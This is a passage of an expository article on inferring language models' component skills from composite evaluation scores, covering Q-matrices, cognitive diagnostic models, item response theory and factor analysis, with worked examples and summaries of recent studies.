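# Inferring an AI system's component skills from composite evaluation scores

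## What a composite score is and what lies behind it

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that researchers give an AI system to find out what it can do. The result is usually a single number, the share of tasks the system got right. That number is hard to interpret when the tasks require several abilities at once. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, use the example of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing systems) meant to test general understanding and reasoning. A single question can require recall of facts, command of language and more than one kind of reasoning. If a system's score rises by five points, nobody can tell from the score which of these abilities improved.

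Researchers in educational testing faced the same difficulty with schoolchildren. From the early 1980s, they developed statistical methods for working out which separate abilities would explain a pattern of passes and failures. In the last few years, several groups have applied these methods to large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

### Terms and a small example

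An *item* is one scored question or task in an evaluation. A *skill* (also called an "attribute", "sub-capability" or "knowledge concept" in the literature) is a component ability that an item may require. An item is a *composite task* if success on it depends on two or more skills.

Suppose an evaluation involves three skills: reading a table (R), converting units (U) and arithmetic (M). Every item needs exactly two of them, so there are three kinds of item, RU, UM and RM. The conversions are all metric and only shift a decimal point, so U requires no arithmetic.

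| Kind of task | Example | R | U | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RU | Find a length in a table of meters and give it in centimeters | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| UM | Add two lengths from a sentence, one in meters and one in centimeters | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RM | Add two lengths from a table, both in meters | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ones and zeros form a *Q-matrix*, a table with a row for each item and a column for each skill, where a 1 means the item requires the skill. (Twenty RU items would have twenty identical rows, but the table above shows each kind of item once.) A *skill profile* describes a system's skills. In the simplest version, it is also a row of ones and zeros, so a system that can read tables and convert units but cannot do arithmetic has the profile 1, 1, 0. Three skills allow eight such profiles. Some methods instead record how much of each skill a system has.

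In this example, System A has skills R and U, and System B has U and M. We assume that a system needs both of a task's skills to do it properly, which is only one of several possible rules for combining skills. On an evaluation with 20 items of each kind, A passes only the RU items and B passes only the UM items, so both score 20 out of 60, or 33%.

In practice, systems sometimes fail tasks they have the skills for and pass tasks they don't. The models allow for this with two error rates. The *slip* rate is the chance of failing an item despite having every skill it needs, and the *guess* rate is the chance of passing it without having them all, by luck or some shortcut. With a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%, A and B would on average produce the results below. System C is a third case with the same total.

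| Kind of task | System A (has R, U) | System B (has U, M) | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RU | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| UM | 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| RM | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| All items | 26 of 60 (43%) | 26 of 60 (43%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |

A reader can't tell the three systems apart from the bottom row alone, but the rows above it show that A probably lacks arithmetic and B probably cannot read tables. Every all-or-nothing profile predicts about 18 passes or about 4 on each kind of task. C's results fall in between, which suggests that it has the skills in part or that the Q-matrix omits something. These inferences require item-level results, meaning a record of which items the system passed, or at least a pass count for each kind of item. Even that record may not be enough, because a system with R alone and a system with no skills would have the same expected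 results on these tasks. The later section on what a set of tasks can reveal covers this problem.

Another weakness of the average is that it depends on the mix of items. If the evaluator doubles the number of RU items, A's score rises to 50% and B's falls to 25% (ignoring slips and guesses), although neither system has changed. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to ordinary benchmark scores, which is that an average treats every item as equally informative about one ability, and the spread of difficulty in the test can bias it.

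Cases like A and B occur in practice. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares two language models on FinQA, a set of questions about company finances. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o and the specialist model FinMA reach similar overall accuracy, but GPT-4o tends to do better on questions that require a calculation, such as the net change in cash, and FinMA on questions that require knowledge of a financial concept, such as identifying total equity. Overall accuracy alone would give a bank little basis for choosing between them.

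The terms "slip" and "guess" can be misleading. Junker and Sijtsma (2001), in *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions*, warn that real slipping and guessing may be the least important sources of the errors these terms describe. The errors also arise when a task is badly worded, the Q-matrix contains a mistake, or a test-taker solves the problem in a way the designer did not foresee. A high guess rate on an item is therefore often a reason to re-examine the item.

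### Why a skill may have no test of its own

The obvious remedy, writing separate items for R, U and M, is not always possible, because some skills cannot be tested alone. Junker and Sijtsma reanalyze the answers of 417 schoolchildren to nine tasks in transitive reasoning, the kind of inference that goes from "A is shorter than B" and "B is shorter than C" to "A is shorter than C". They break the tasks down into six hypothetical skills. Three concern the property being compared (length, size or weight), and three concern how many premises the child has to hold in memory. Every task needs at least two of the six, and this seems hard to avoid, because a child cannot reason about an order without something to put in order or without keeping the premises in mind. Although a standard model with a single ability score fitted these data well, Junker and Sijtsma conclude that the total score "will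 not help" a teacher who wants to know whether a particular child can reason this way about weight.

A more ordinary obstacle is the effort required. Kuang and colleagues had three annotators write 210 questions, three for each of 70 financial concepts, and the other two annotators reviewed each question. Few benchmarks are built this way. They also found that the accounting questions in an older test, FinEval, cluster around a few concepts such as total revenue and net income and mostly neglect others, such as taxes. Longer tasks require more effort because a separate test of a late step has to recreate the situation that the earlier steps would have produced.

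An isolated test of a dangerous ability is also a hazard, because it has to specify exactly what the ability consists of and what success looks like. Evaluators may reasonably prefer not to build or circulate one.

Outsiders are also limited to the results a developer chooses to publish. A developer may have tested the parts of an operation separately but released only the results for the whole. According to Jo and Wilson, nearly all current AI evaluations report simple aggregate statistics. An outsider can still try to infer component skills from pass rates for each composite task, but not from a single average over all of them.

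### Three ways to model the same results

The average score rests on classical test theory, though few people who report one mention it. The theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, which averages out to zero and is unrelated to the test-taker's ability. In a historical review, Sijtsma and Junker describe it as the dominant statistical approach to testing until Lord and Novick presented it alongside rival approaches in 1968. It requires no difficulty ratings or list of skills. It may well be enough for someone who wants to know how a system will do on more tasks drawn from the same mix. Applied to the example, it gives A, B and C the same 43%.

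Item response theory replaces the average with an estimate of ability, a number θ on a continuous scale, and models the chance of passing each item from θ and the item's properties. In a common form, that chance is σ(aθ − b), where b is the item's difficulty, a is its discrimination (how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers), and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two systems with equal averages can receive different values of θ if they pass items with different discrimination. But if RU, UM and RM items are equally hard and equally discriminating, A and B receive the same θ, which still does not show what either of them lacks. The model can still predict very well. Arda and colleagues compared it with their own skill-based model on items that were in both models' training data. The one-ability model ranked a randomly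 chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure 86% of the time, and the skill-based model did so 82% of the time. Since a skill profile does not automatically predict better, the case for using one has to rest on what it explains.

Item response theory also has multidimensional versions, where θ is a list of numbers. These can in principle represent the difference between A and B, but without a Q-matrix nothing ties each number to a particular skill. Arda and colleagues trained one such model, IRTNet, several times on the same kind of data from different random starts. The correlation between runs for the same dimension was about zero, and it rose to only 0.10 to 0.43 after they rotated the runs into the best possible alignment. Their own model, which has a fixed Q-matrix, reached 0.96. That figure measures only repeatability, because a wrong Q-matrix would also keep the dimensions consistent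 across runs.

A *cognitive diagnostic model* uses the item results and the Q-matrix to estimate a skill profile, usually of ones and zeros, along with slip and guess rates for the items. For System A, the profile would show R and U as present and M as absent. In the best-known version, DINA (short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"), a system normally passes an item only if it has every skill the item needs. Other versions combine skills differently. The extra detail requires a further assumption that the Q-matrix lists the right skills and matches them correctly to the items.

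In work on AI systems, the second and third families are no longer clearly distinct. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, describe their method as multidimensional item response theory, while Arda and colleagues call theirs a cognitive diagnosis model. Yet both groups adapt the same neural-network design, use a Q-matrix, and give each system a graded level between 0 and 1 on every skill. For such methods, the label is less informative than whether the method uses a Q-matrix and whether it treats skills as all-or-nothing or graded.

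### From educational testing to AI systems

Kikumi Tatsuoka, a statistician who worked at the American testing organization ETS and later at Columbia University's Teachers College, began this line of research around 1980. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, trace the Q-matrix to a paper that she published in 1983. Her method, the rule-space model, sorts test-takers by which skills their answers suggest they have mastered. Gierl, Leighton and Hunka, in *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis*, a teaching module from 2000, explain it with one of her fraction problems, 2½ + 4²⁄₄. To solve it the way they set out, a pupil has to add integers, multiply them, turn mixed numbers into improper fractions, and divide. A wrong answer on its own could come from a gap in any of the four.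 (Their Q-matrix has the skills as rows and the items as columns, the reverse of the layout above, and a reader who goes back to the older papers will meet both.)

The practical appeal was that students could receive a diagnostic report. *Kikumi Tatsuoka*, a 2003 profile from Teachers College, describes two students who both scored 500 on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college entrance test. One had trouble combining material from two passages and following grammatically complex text. The other struggled to apply general background knowledge and to grasp a passage as a whole. The College Board, which runs the SAT, was then starting to send out reports of this kind.

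Junker and Sijtsma (2001) set out DINA in the form that later authors cite, although they credit the underlying model to work from the 1970s and 1980s. By the end of the 2000s there were many competing models, and it was unclear how they were related. De la Torre (2011), in *The Generalized DINA Model Framework*, showed that several of them are special cases of one general model, G-DINA, which relaxes DINA's assumptions. *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), a test for introductory physics courses, still uses the simpler DINA model.

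The scale of these studies changed when researchers moved to AI systems. Junker and Sijtsma had 417 children, nine tasks and six skills. Kuang and colleagues ran 30 language models themselves and profiled them on 70 financial concepts, and Zhang and colleagues did the same with 41 models and 35 mathematical abilities. Liu and colleagues fitted a DINA model to the answers of 2,765 language models on 903 hard mathematics questions. Arda and colleagues used existing results from the RouterEval dataset, with 3,811 models, 9,523 items and 100 skills. An evaluator with one new system and a few dozen tasks has much less data to work with.

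The borrowed assumptions may not carry over well to language models. Jo and Wilson point out that all these models treat any variation the skills don't explain as random error, independent across items. That approximation is tolerable for people, but language models' answers shift systematically with a question's phrasing, its formatting and the settings under which the models run. In the example, a system that has trouble with one table layout might appear to have a high slip rate on RU and RM items, or to lack R altogether, depending on how many of the tables used that layout.

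*Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026), a preprint from an education company, argues that schools still make little use of cognitive diagnostic models because, before any statistical analysis, experts have to read every question and decide by hand which skills it needs.

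## Listing the skills and recording which tasks need them

The later statistical methods mostly take the Q-matrix as given, so a mistake in it carries over into the skill profiles. Somebody has to choose the skills, label every item, merge labels that mean the same thing, check whether different labellers agree, and revise the matrix when results come in.

### Building the table

How finely to divide the skills depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. In the example from the previous section, an evaluator could treat arithmetic (M) as one skill or split it into addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Splitting it gives six skills instead of three and 64 possible profiles instead of eight, and the evaluator still has only 60 items to tell them apart. The split is worthwhile only if some systems can, for example, add but not divide, and if someone would act differently knowing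 this. Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to the choice. When Arda and colleagues tried seven lists of between 50 and 500 skills, their method's chance of ranking a random pass above a random failure (the AUC) stayed between 0.716 and 0.721.

Sometimes a ready-made list exists, such as an exam syllabus or, for cyber evaluations, a published taxonomy of attack tactics. Otherwise the labeller works through each item and asks, at every step, what a system would have to be able to do. The first attempt usually has several names for the same skill:

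| Kind of task | Skills as first written down | R | U | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RU | look up a length in a table; change meters to centimeters | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| UM | put two lengths in the same unit; add decimals | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RM | find two cells of a table; add lengths | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Merging reduces six phrases to three skills, but it can also lose something. A UM item requires the system to notice that the units differ, whereas an RU item asks for centimeters outright. If noticing is the hard part, U is really two skills. (Some researchers also replace the 1 with a graded demand level, which a later section covers.)

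Next, a second person labels the items independently. Most cells are zero, so raw agreement overstates how similar the two tables are. In the physics test used in *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the experts' table has 76 ones in 884 cells, so a labeller who wrote only zeros would agree with the experts on 91% of cells. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed share of matching cells and c is the share expected to match by chance, given how many ones each person writes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the all-zeros labeller.

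A single wrong entry can reverse a diagnosis. Suppose a labeller thinks of RM items as a test of reading tables and forgets to mark arithmetic, so that one cell changes from 1 to 0. System A has R and U, and it passed 18 of 20 RU items and 4 of 20 of each other kind. With the slip rate of 10% and guess rate of 20% used earlier, the predictions are:

| | RU | UM | RM, correct table | RM, arithmetic left out |
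|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted passes with R and U | 18 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Predicted passes with U only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| System A's passes | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The profile "R and U" matches A's results exactly with the correct table, but no profile matches them with the wrong one. "R and U" then predicts far too many passes on RM items, and "U only" predicts far too few on RU items. The second mismatch is less improbable, so A's results are about 77 times as likely under "U only" as under "R and U", the true profile. The evaluator would conclude that A cannot read tables, when it actually lacks arithmetic. System B's diagnosis stays the same, so a comparison between the two systems would also be wrong.

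This mistake is detectable with data from many systems. RM items would show a high slip rate, because systems that can read tables but cannot add would keep failing items that supposedly need only R. If the labeller instead drops U from the RU row, the mistake is harder to catch, because "R only" and "R and U" then both predict A's results perfectly. The evaluator loses the evidence that A can convert units, and the fit shows no sign of the error.

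### Tables written by experts

Kuang and colleagues took the most controlled approach. They drew the 70 concepts for FinCDM, their framework for diagnosing financial language models, from the syllabus of China's accountancy exam and wrote questions to match. The writers were an undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor of finance. Each question had two reviewers, who checked whether it fitted its intended concept and then labelled it themselves from the list of 70. The writers had to replace any question that both reviewers rejected. Agreement on the concepts was very high, at 0.937 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

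The agreement is high partly because of how the team wrote the questions. Their instructions called for each question to assess only one concept, so the test contains few composite tasks, and much of the diagnosis follows directly from counting the correct answers for each concept. For example, FinCDM reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not mastered two of the concepts, and the model had failed all three questions on each. Five auditing experts who did not know the original labels then assigned concepts to these six questions, and 28 of their 30 labels matched the originals. This is good evidence that the labels are right, but little evidence on whether the method could separate skills that only occur together.

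FinCDM looks for a small number of hidden dimensions that explain both the experts' table and the models' answers, rather than treating the experts' table as fixed. If Q is the experts' table and X is the table of answers, with a row for each question and a column for each model, the method finds non-negative matrices such that X ≈ EU and Q ≈ EV. E links questions to the hidden dimensions, U gives each model's strength on those dimensions, and V links the dimensions to the 70 concepts. Multiplying the transpose of U by V then gives each model's mastery of each concept. Because related concepts share dimensions, answers on one help estimate mastery of another, which partly makes up for the very little data that three questions per concept provide.

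The resulting profiles can differ sharply from the scores. GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, passed the mastery threshold on 40 of the 70 concepts with 63% accuracy, while a version of ByteDance's Doubao passed it on 34 with 84% accuracy. This could happen if GLM-4 gets nearly everything right on some concepts and nearly everything wrong on the rest. Kuang and colleagues report that FinCDM reproduces 94% of the answers, against 75% for the better of two rival methods. But this figure measures how closely the method's reconstructed answers match the observed ones, not how well it predicts new answers.

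Experts can also label an existing test. The same team labelled 101 FinEval questions and found uneven coverage. The questions involved only 38 of the 70 concepts, and commercial law alone appeared 13 times. A Q-matrix can therefore reveal a gap in an evaluation before any system has taken it.

### Tables written by a language model

For SkillEval, Arda and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each of the 9,523 questions with two to four skills and mark the most important one as "primary". They told the model not to use vague labels such as "problem solving" and to write phrases that combine a mental process with a subject area. The model produced 13,276 different phrases. The researchers merged these into 100 skills using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

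At first they kept only the primary skill for each question. That left ten of the 100 skills with no questions and 43% with fewer than ten, which was too few for the model to learn from. Keeping every required skill left no skill without questions, lowered the share with fewer than ten to 36%, and raised the average number of questions per skill from 95 to 139. The spread is very uneven, since one skill, judging the truth of nested statements, has 1,880 questions.

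A more basic reason to prefer the full list for composite tasks is that recording only the primary skill would repeat the mistake from the RM example on every composite item. SkillEval only partly avoids this, because its merging step often put an item's phrases under the same skill. The average fell from 2.9 phrases per item to about 1.5 skills, so more than half of the items ended up with only one skill.

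To check the labels, three engineers reviewed 780 question-skill pairings and accepted 84% of them by majority vote, with a kappa of 0.715 between annotators. They judged whether the listed skills were needed, but not whether needed skills were missing, so they would not have caught an omission like the one that misled the evaluator about System A. Some of the merged skills are also broader than their names. For example, the 451 items under "Quadratic Formula" include one that asks where √(√(x² − 16) − 3) is defined, which can be answered without the formula.

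The labels also depend on what the labelling model is shown. Two runs that used only the questions shared 73% of the words in their labels (the words common to both, as a share of all the words used). When the model also saw a worked solution, the overlap with a question-only run fell to 37%. A second language model judged neither set better overall. This suggests that there is often more than one reasonable way to describe the skills a question requires.

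SkillEval predicted results reasonably well. On questions held back from training, it was somewhat worse than IRTNet, the model with unnamed dimensions, at distinguishing passes from failures (AUC of 0.72 against 0.75), but better at predicting each language model's score within each benchmark. When the researchers used the profiles to choose a language model for each question, 65.7% of the answers were correct, compared with 61.6% when they always used the strongest model.

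It is less clear whether the profiles measure separate skills. The estimates correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on held-back questions that needed the same skills, but that could be because strong models do well at most things. Arda and colleagues therefore tested whether a skill estimate predicts accuracy on that skill beyond what other scores predict. When they controlled for overall accuracy, the average correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.22 for shuffled skill labels. It fell to 0.135 when they controlled for scores on the five benchmarks, and to 0.021 when they controlled for scores on the benchmarks' 38 subtasks. An evaluator who already had the subtask scores would have learned almost nothing more from the skill profile.

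Two studies from education compare tables written by language models with tables made by experts. Fan, Bialo and Li (2026), in *The Use of AI Tools to Develop and Validate Q-Matrices*, gave several models the training materials that four human raters had received for a reading test with 20 items and five skills. The reference was a table that earlier researchers had built from expert judgment and from students thinking aloud, and had then checked against test results. The models' kappas with this table were:

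| Developer | May 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.63 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.42 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 0.33 (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 0.26 (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |
| DeepSeek | 0.26 (V3) | 0.21 (V3.2) |
| OpenAI | 0.24 (ChatGPT 4.5) | 0.16 (ChatGPT 5.2) |

The four human raters scored between 0.42 and 0.63, below Gemini 2.5 Pro but above all the newer models, so trained people don't agree especially well on this task either. The decline in the newer models may be partly noise, since answers vary from run to run, but one cause is visible. ChatGPT 5.2 marked no item as needing vocabulary or syntax, on the grounds that no question depended on rare words or complex sentences. In the reference table, 11 items need vocabulary and five need syntax. Syntax never appears alone in that table, so it has to be inferred from composite items, and using ChatGPT's table would have removed it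 from the analysis.

Agreement between two language models is weak evidence that a table is right. ChatGPT 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 agreed with each other almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.97), but neither came close to matching the reference.

In the physics study by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, a table that differed from the experts' table was better at predicting results. The columns of their Q-matrix are misconceptions, such as the belief that metals are naturally colder, rather than skills. The model's output was practically unusable with an open-ended prompt. When given a fixed list of misconceptions, it marked too many, often because a question merely shared a keyword with one. Later prompts added examples that five physics education researchers had worked through, along with rules for rejecting weak matches. OpenAI's GPT-5 marked 93 cells with high confidence, and 41 of these were among the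 76 that the experts marked. The formula above gives a kappa of about 0.43.

Yet in a model fitted to the answers of about 614 students, GPT-5's best table reached an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.717 for the experts' table. The experts may have overlooked real misconceptions, since people who know a subject well tend to forget what beginners find hard. The extra entries may also have improved the fit for reasons unrelated to their names. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues write that better fit does not establish that a table describes what students actually think. They recommend treating the model's suggestions as hypotheses for experts to review, which seems right for AI evaluations too.

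### Tables learned from results and question text

Liu and colleagues drafted a table of skills from the text of the questions, then corrected it using the evaluation results. To make the draft, they embedded each of 903 mathematics questions together with its worked solution and grouped the questions into 28 clusters. Each cluster had at least ten questions, all from the same one of the benchmark's seven official question types. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then described the skill behind each cluster. The provisional table assigned exactly one skill to each question.

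An algorithm then revises the table and the skill profiles together. It draws each system's skills at random, with probabilities that depend on the current table and the system's answers. It redraws each entry of the table in the same way from the current skills and all the answers, updates the slip and guess rates, and repeats. For each entry, the log-odds that the question needs the skill are

evidence from the answers + log(r / (1 − r)),

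where r is 0.9 if the provisional table has a 1 in that cell and 0.1 if it has a 0. The second term is therefore about +2.2 or −2.2. The first term is a sum over all 2,765 systems, so it takes only 100 systems contributing 0.03 each to outweigh the text. The provisional table guides the result but does not hold it in place for long.

To test the method, Liu and colleagues ran a recovery study, meaning that they generated artificial results from known tables and profiles and checked whether the algorithm could reconstruct them. Some of the results for 30 skills, with a weaker provisional table (r of 0.6 or 0.4), were:

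| Items | Systems | Slip and guess rates | Table rows fully correct | Skill profiles fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 30% | 86.0% | 51.0% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 100% | 61.2% |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 100% | 94.0% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 20% | 100% | 97.8% |

Even at 51%, about 98% of the individual skill entries were right, but with 30 skills per profile, even a low error rate leaves many profiles with at least one mistake. Adding systems mainly improves the table, while adding items or reducing noise mainly improves the profiles. Once the table is right, someone diagnosing a single system therefore gains little from more data about other systems.

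The simulated conditions were easier than the real data. Half of the simulated items tested one skill alone, and the mathematical guarantee behind the method also assumes that every skill has such items. So the figures do not show that the method can recover a skill that is never tested alone. The simulated slip rate was also at most 30%, while the average estimated rate on the real mathematics questions was about 50%. That high rate means either that systems often fail questions they have the skills for, or that the 28 skills omit much of what the questions require.

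The algorithm's revisions vary in quality. For a question about the shortest distance from the origin to a curve, the provisional table listed only "range of functions". The algorithm added "solve equations", which the solution requires. In another question, two quadratic equations share a root, and the task is to find every possible value of a + b. The algorithm removed the complex-number skill from this question's entry. Liu and colleagues defend the removal by arguing that the solution needs no explicit calculation with complex numbers. But one of the two answers comes from the case where the shared root is not real, and a system that ignored that case would get the question wrong.

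### Starting without a skill list

Another option is to skip the list and extract the skills from patterns in the scores. Factor analysis, the standard tool for this, treats a system's score on a benchmark as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors, plus error. With two factors,

score = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + error,

where f₁ and f₂ belong to the system and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ belong to the benchmark. The analyst estimates all of these from the correlations between benchmarks, and then names each factor after looking at the benchmarks with large weights on it. Nobody has to label any items, and benchmark totals are enough, which makes the approach attractive to outsiders. BenchMIRT, from the research institute Ai2, also belongs to this group of methods.

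In practice, one general factor tends to explain most of the variance in benchmark scores. Arda and colleagues cite metabench, a 2025 study of about 5,000 language models on six benchmarks, in which a single factor explained 79% of the variance. A single factor would explain about that much if every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.75.

Scale is an obvious reason for skills to be correlated. Models with more parameters and more training data tend to do better at almost everything, so in a sample with a wide range of model sizes, differences in size can outweigh differences in particular skills. Suppose that scale contributes four times as much variance to each of two skills as everything else combined. If the skills have nothing else in common, their correlation will be 0.8 across the sample and zero among systems of equal scale. The structured capabilities model is an attempt to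 separate scale from capability. This is difficult because larger models often do have more skills, so subtracting the effect of size would remove real differences along with the misleading ones.

Composite tasks can produce a general factor even without an effect of scale. Suppose many systems take the earlier RU, UM and RM tasks, and each system has R, U and M independently with probability 1/2. Ignoring slips and guesses, a system passes RU items with probability 1/4. It passes both RU and UM items only if it has all three skills, which has probability 1/8. The correlation between the two results is (1/8 − 1/16)/(3/16), or 1/3, and the same holds for the other pairs. The largest factor then explains 56% of the variance, although this population has no general ability and the factor appears only because the tasks share skills.

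The analyst cannot identify R, U and M from the remaining variance either, because it divides equally between two further factors and the data give no reason to prefer one pair of directions over another. If the analyst keeps all three factors and rotates them into the simplest pattern, each factor corresponds to one kind of task. Someone might name the first factor "working with tables of measurements" as if it were a single skill, even though it combines two skills. The same freedom to rotate helps explain why IRTNet's unnamed dimensions changed from one training run to the next.

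A name given to a factor after the analysis is a guess about what the benchmarks with large weights have in common. If those are mathematics and coding benchmarks, the factor might be reasoning, the ability to keep to a required answer format, or exposure to technical text in training. Factors also reflect only differences among the systems in the sample. A skill that almost none of them has will produce hardly any variation in the scores, so it won't appear as a factor even if it is important to the evaluator.

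For these reasons, factor extraction is probably more useful for checking a skill list than for replacing one. If results on two items remain correlated after the analyst accounts for the skills in the Q-matrix, the items may share a requirement that the matrix omits, and someone should reread them.

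## Choosing how skills combine to produce success

A Q-matrix records which skills a task involves, but not what happens when a system has only some of them. The examples so far have assumed that a system needs both of a task's skills to succeed. Some tasks don't require both, and the same passes and failures can imply a different skill profile under a different rule for combining skills.

### Rules for skills that are present or absent

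An RU item involves reading a table and converting units. Let R be 1 if the system can read tables and 0 if it cannot, and define U the same way for unit conversion.

Under the conjunctive rule (DINA), the system is equipped for the item only if the product R × U equals 1. An equipped system passes with probability 1 − s, where s is the slip rate, and any other system passes with probability g, the guess rate. The disjunctive rule (DINO, where the "o" stands for "or") replaces the product with 1 − (1 − R)(1 − U), which equals 1 if the system has at least one of the two skills. Under the additive rule, each skill raises the chance of success by its own amount:

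P(pass) = δ₀ + δ₁R + δ₂U.

De la Torre's general model, G-DINA, adds one more term:

P(pass) = δ₀ + δ₁R + δ₂U + δ₁₂RU.

Here δ₀ is the chance of passing with neither skill, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the gains from each skill alone. The interaction δ₁₂ is whatever having both skills adds beyond the two separate gains. As *Learning Large Q-matrix by Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2020) explains, the first three are normally zero or positive, while the interaction can take either sign. The other rules are special cases, as these invented numbers for a single item show:

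| Rule | δ₀ | δ₁ | δ₂ | δ₁₂ | Neither skill | R only | U only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive (DINA) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Disjunctive (DINO) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Additive | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 20% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| G-DINA, one possible case | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 90% |

The conjunctive rule suits tasks with several required steps, so it is popular for exam problems. The disjunctive rule suits tasks that can be solved in more than one way, such as a question that a system can answer from memory or by searching a document. According to *On the Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017), researchers often use the disjunctive rule in psychiatric assessment, where any one of several disorders can produce the same symptom. The additive rule is plausible for a multiple-choice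 question on which each skill eliminates some of the wrong options.

The two middle columns of results show whether the choice was wrong. If systems with only one of the skills pass RU items clearly more often than systems with neither, the conjunctive rule is wrong for those items. If they pass clearly less often than systems with both, the disjunctive rule is wrong. The additive rule is wrong if the gain from having both skills is much larger or smaller than the sum of the separate gains. However, the evaluator can't observe which skills each system has and must infer them using a rule, so a wrong rule can put systems in the wrong groups, which can hide the misfit. It is safer to fit G-DINA first and see which of the simpler patterns its coefficients resemble.

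G-DINA requires more data than DINA. DINA has two parameters per item however many skills the item needs, as *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) points out, whereas G-DINA has 2ᵏ for an item that needs k skills, or 16 for an item that needs four. Thousands of test-takers provide enough data to fit it. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), a study of a widely used mechanics test, switched to G-DINA because the all-or-nothing rule in earlier work on the test was too restrictive. An evaluator with results from a dozen systems probably has to choose a simple rule by reading the tasks. The choice of rule also affects whether a skill without its own test can be recovered at all, which the next section covers.

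### Rules for graded skills

If skills come in degrees, the usual choice is multidimensional item response theory. Its standard form is *compensatory*, meaning that strength in one skill offsets weakness in another:

P(pass) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b).

The symbols are those of the single-ability formula, with a separate θ and a for each skill. The non-compensatory form gives each skill its own hurdle and multiplies the chances of clearing them:

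P(pass) = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁)) × σ(a₂(θ₂ − b₂)).

Suppose every a is 1 and every b is 0. A system with middling abilities (0, 0) and a lopsided one with abilities (2, −2) both pass 50% of the time under the compensatory rule. Under the product rule, the middling system passes 25% of the time and the lopsided one only 10%. (Methods that fit graded profiles to language models sometimes use a softened minimum instead of a product, and a later section tests one.)

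*Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x as a task that suits the product rule, because a pupil must understand both fractions and equations to solve it. A compensatory rule fits better when one ability can make up for a lack of another, as when background knowledge helps a reader understand a sentence whose grammar is too hard.

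Choosing the compensatory rule by mistake is easy to overlook. In earlier simulations that Tamano and colleagues review, both rules recovered skills about equally well on average from data that the product rule had generated. The errors were concentrated among test-takers who were strong in one skill and weak in the other, and whose stronger skill was greatly underestimated. Tamano and colleagues explain why this happens. Consider an item with difficult arithmetic and a very simple table. Under the compensatory model, this item mainly measures arithmetic. If a system is excellent at arithmetic but cannot read even simple tables, it fails the item, and the failure mostly lowers its estimated arithmetic skill. An evaluator should therefore check the fit separately for systems with uneven profiles, especially if the aim is to find out whether a system has a dangerous strength. However, accurate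 estimates are harder to obtain with the product rule, according to *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026).

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules by giving 11 language models 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds, with different amounts of room to reason. A product rule with two abilities correctly predicted 86.1% of the results held back from fitting, compared with 84.7% for both a single ability and two abilities under a compensatory rule. One ability seems to be working out what a single action does, and the other working out which situations are reachable. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but hardly the second.

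Huang and colleagues conclude that strength in one ability does not fully make up for weakness in the other. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because their compensatory formula is σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d), with no weights that vary between items. For any system, θ₁ + θ₂ is a single number, so the formula is equivalent to the single-ability model and could not have fitted much better. The result is decent evidence for the two-ability product model over the single-ability model, but it doesn't show whether a compensatory rule with item-specific weights would have fitted as well.

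### One set of results under four theories

Jo and Wilson tested how much the choice of theory matters. They ran seven small open models on eight tasks, such as picking a rhyming word, detecting sarcasm and recommending a film, wording each question 20 ways. They analyzed the answers in four ways: average accuracy, item response theory, a conjunctive diagnostic model with graded skills, and a Bayesian network, in which having one skill can make another more likely.

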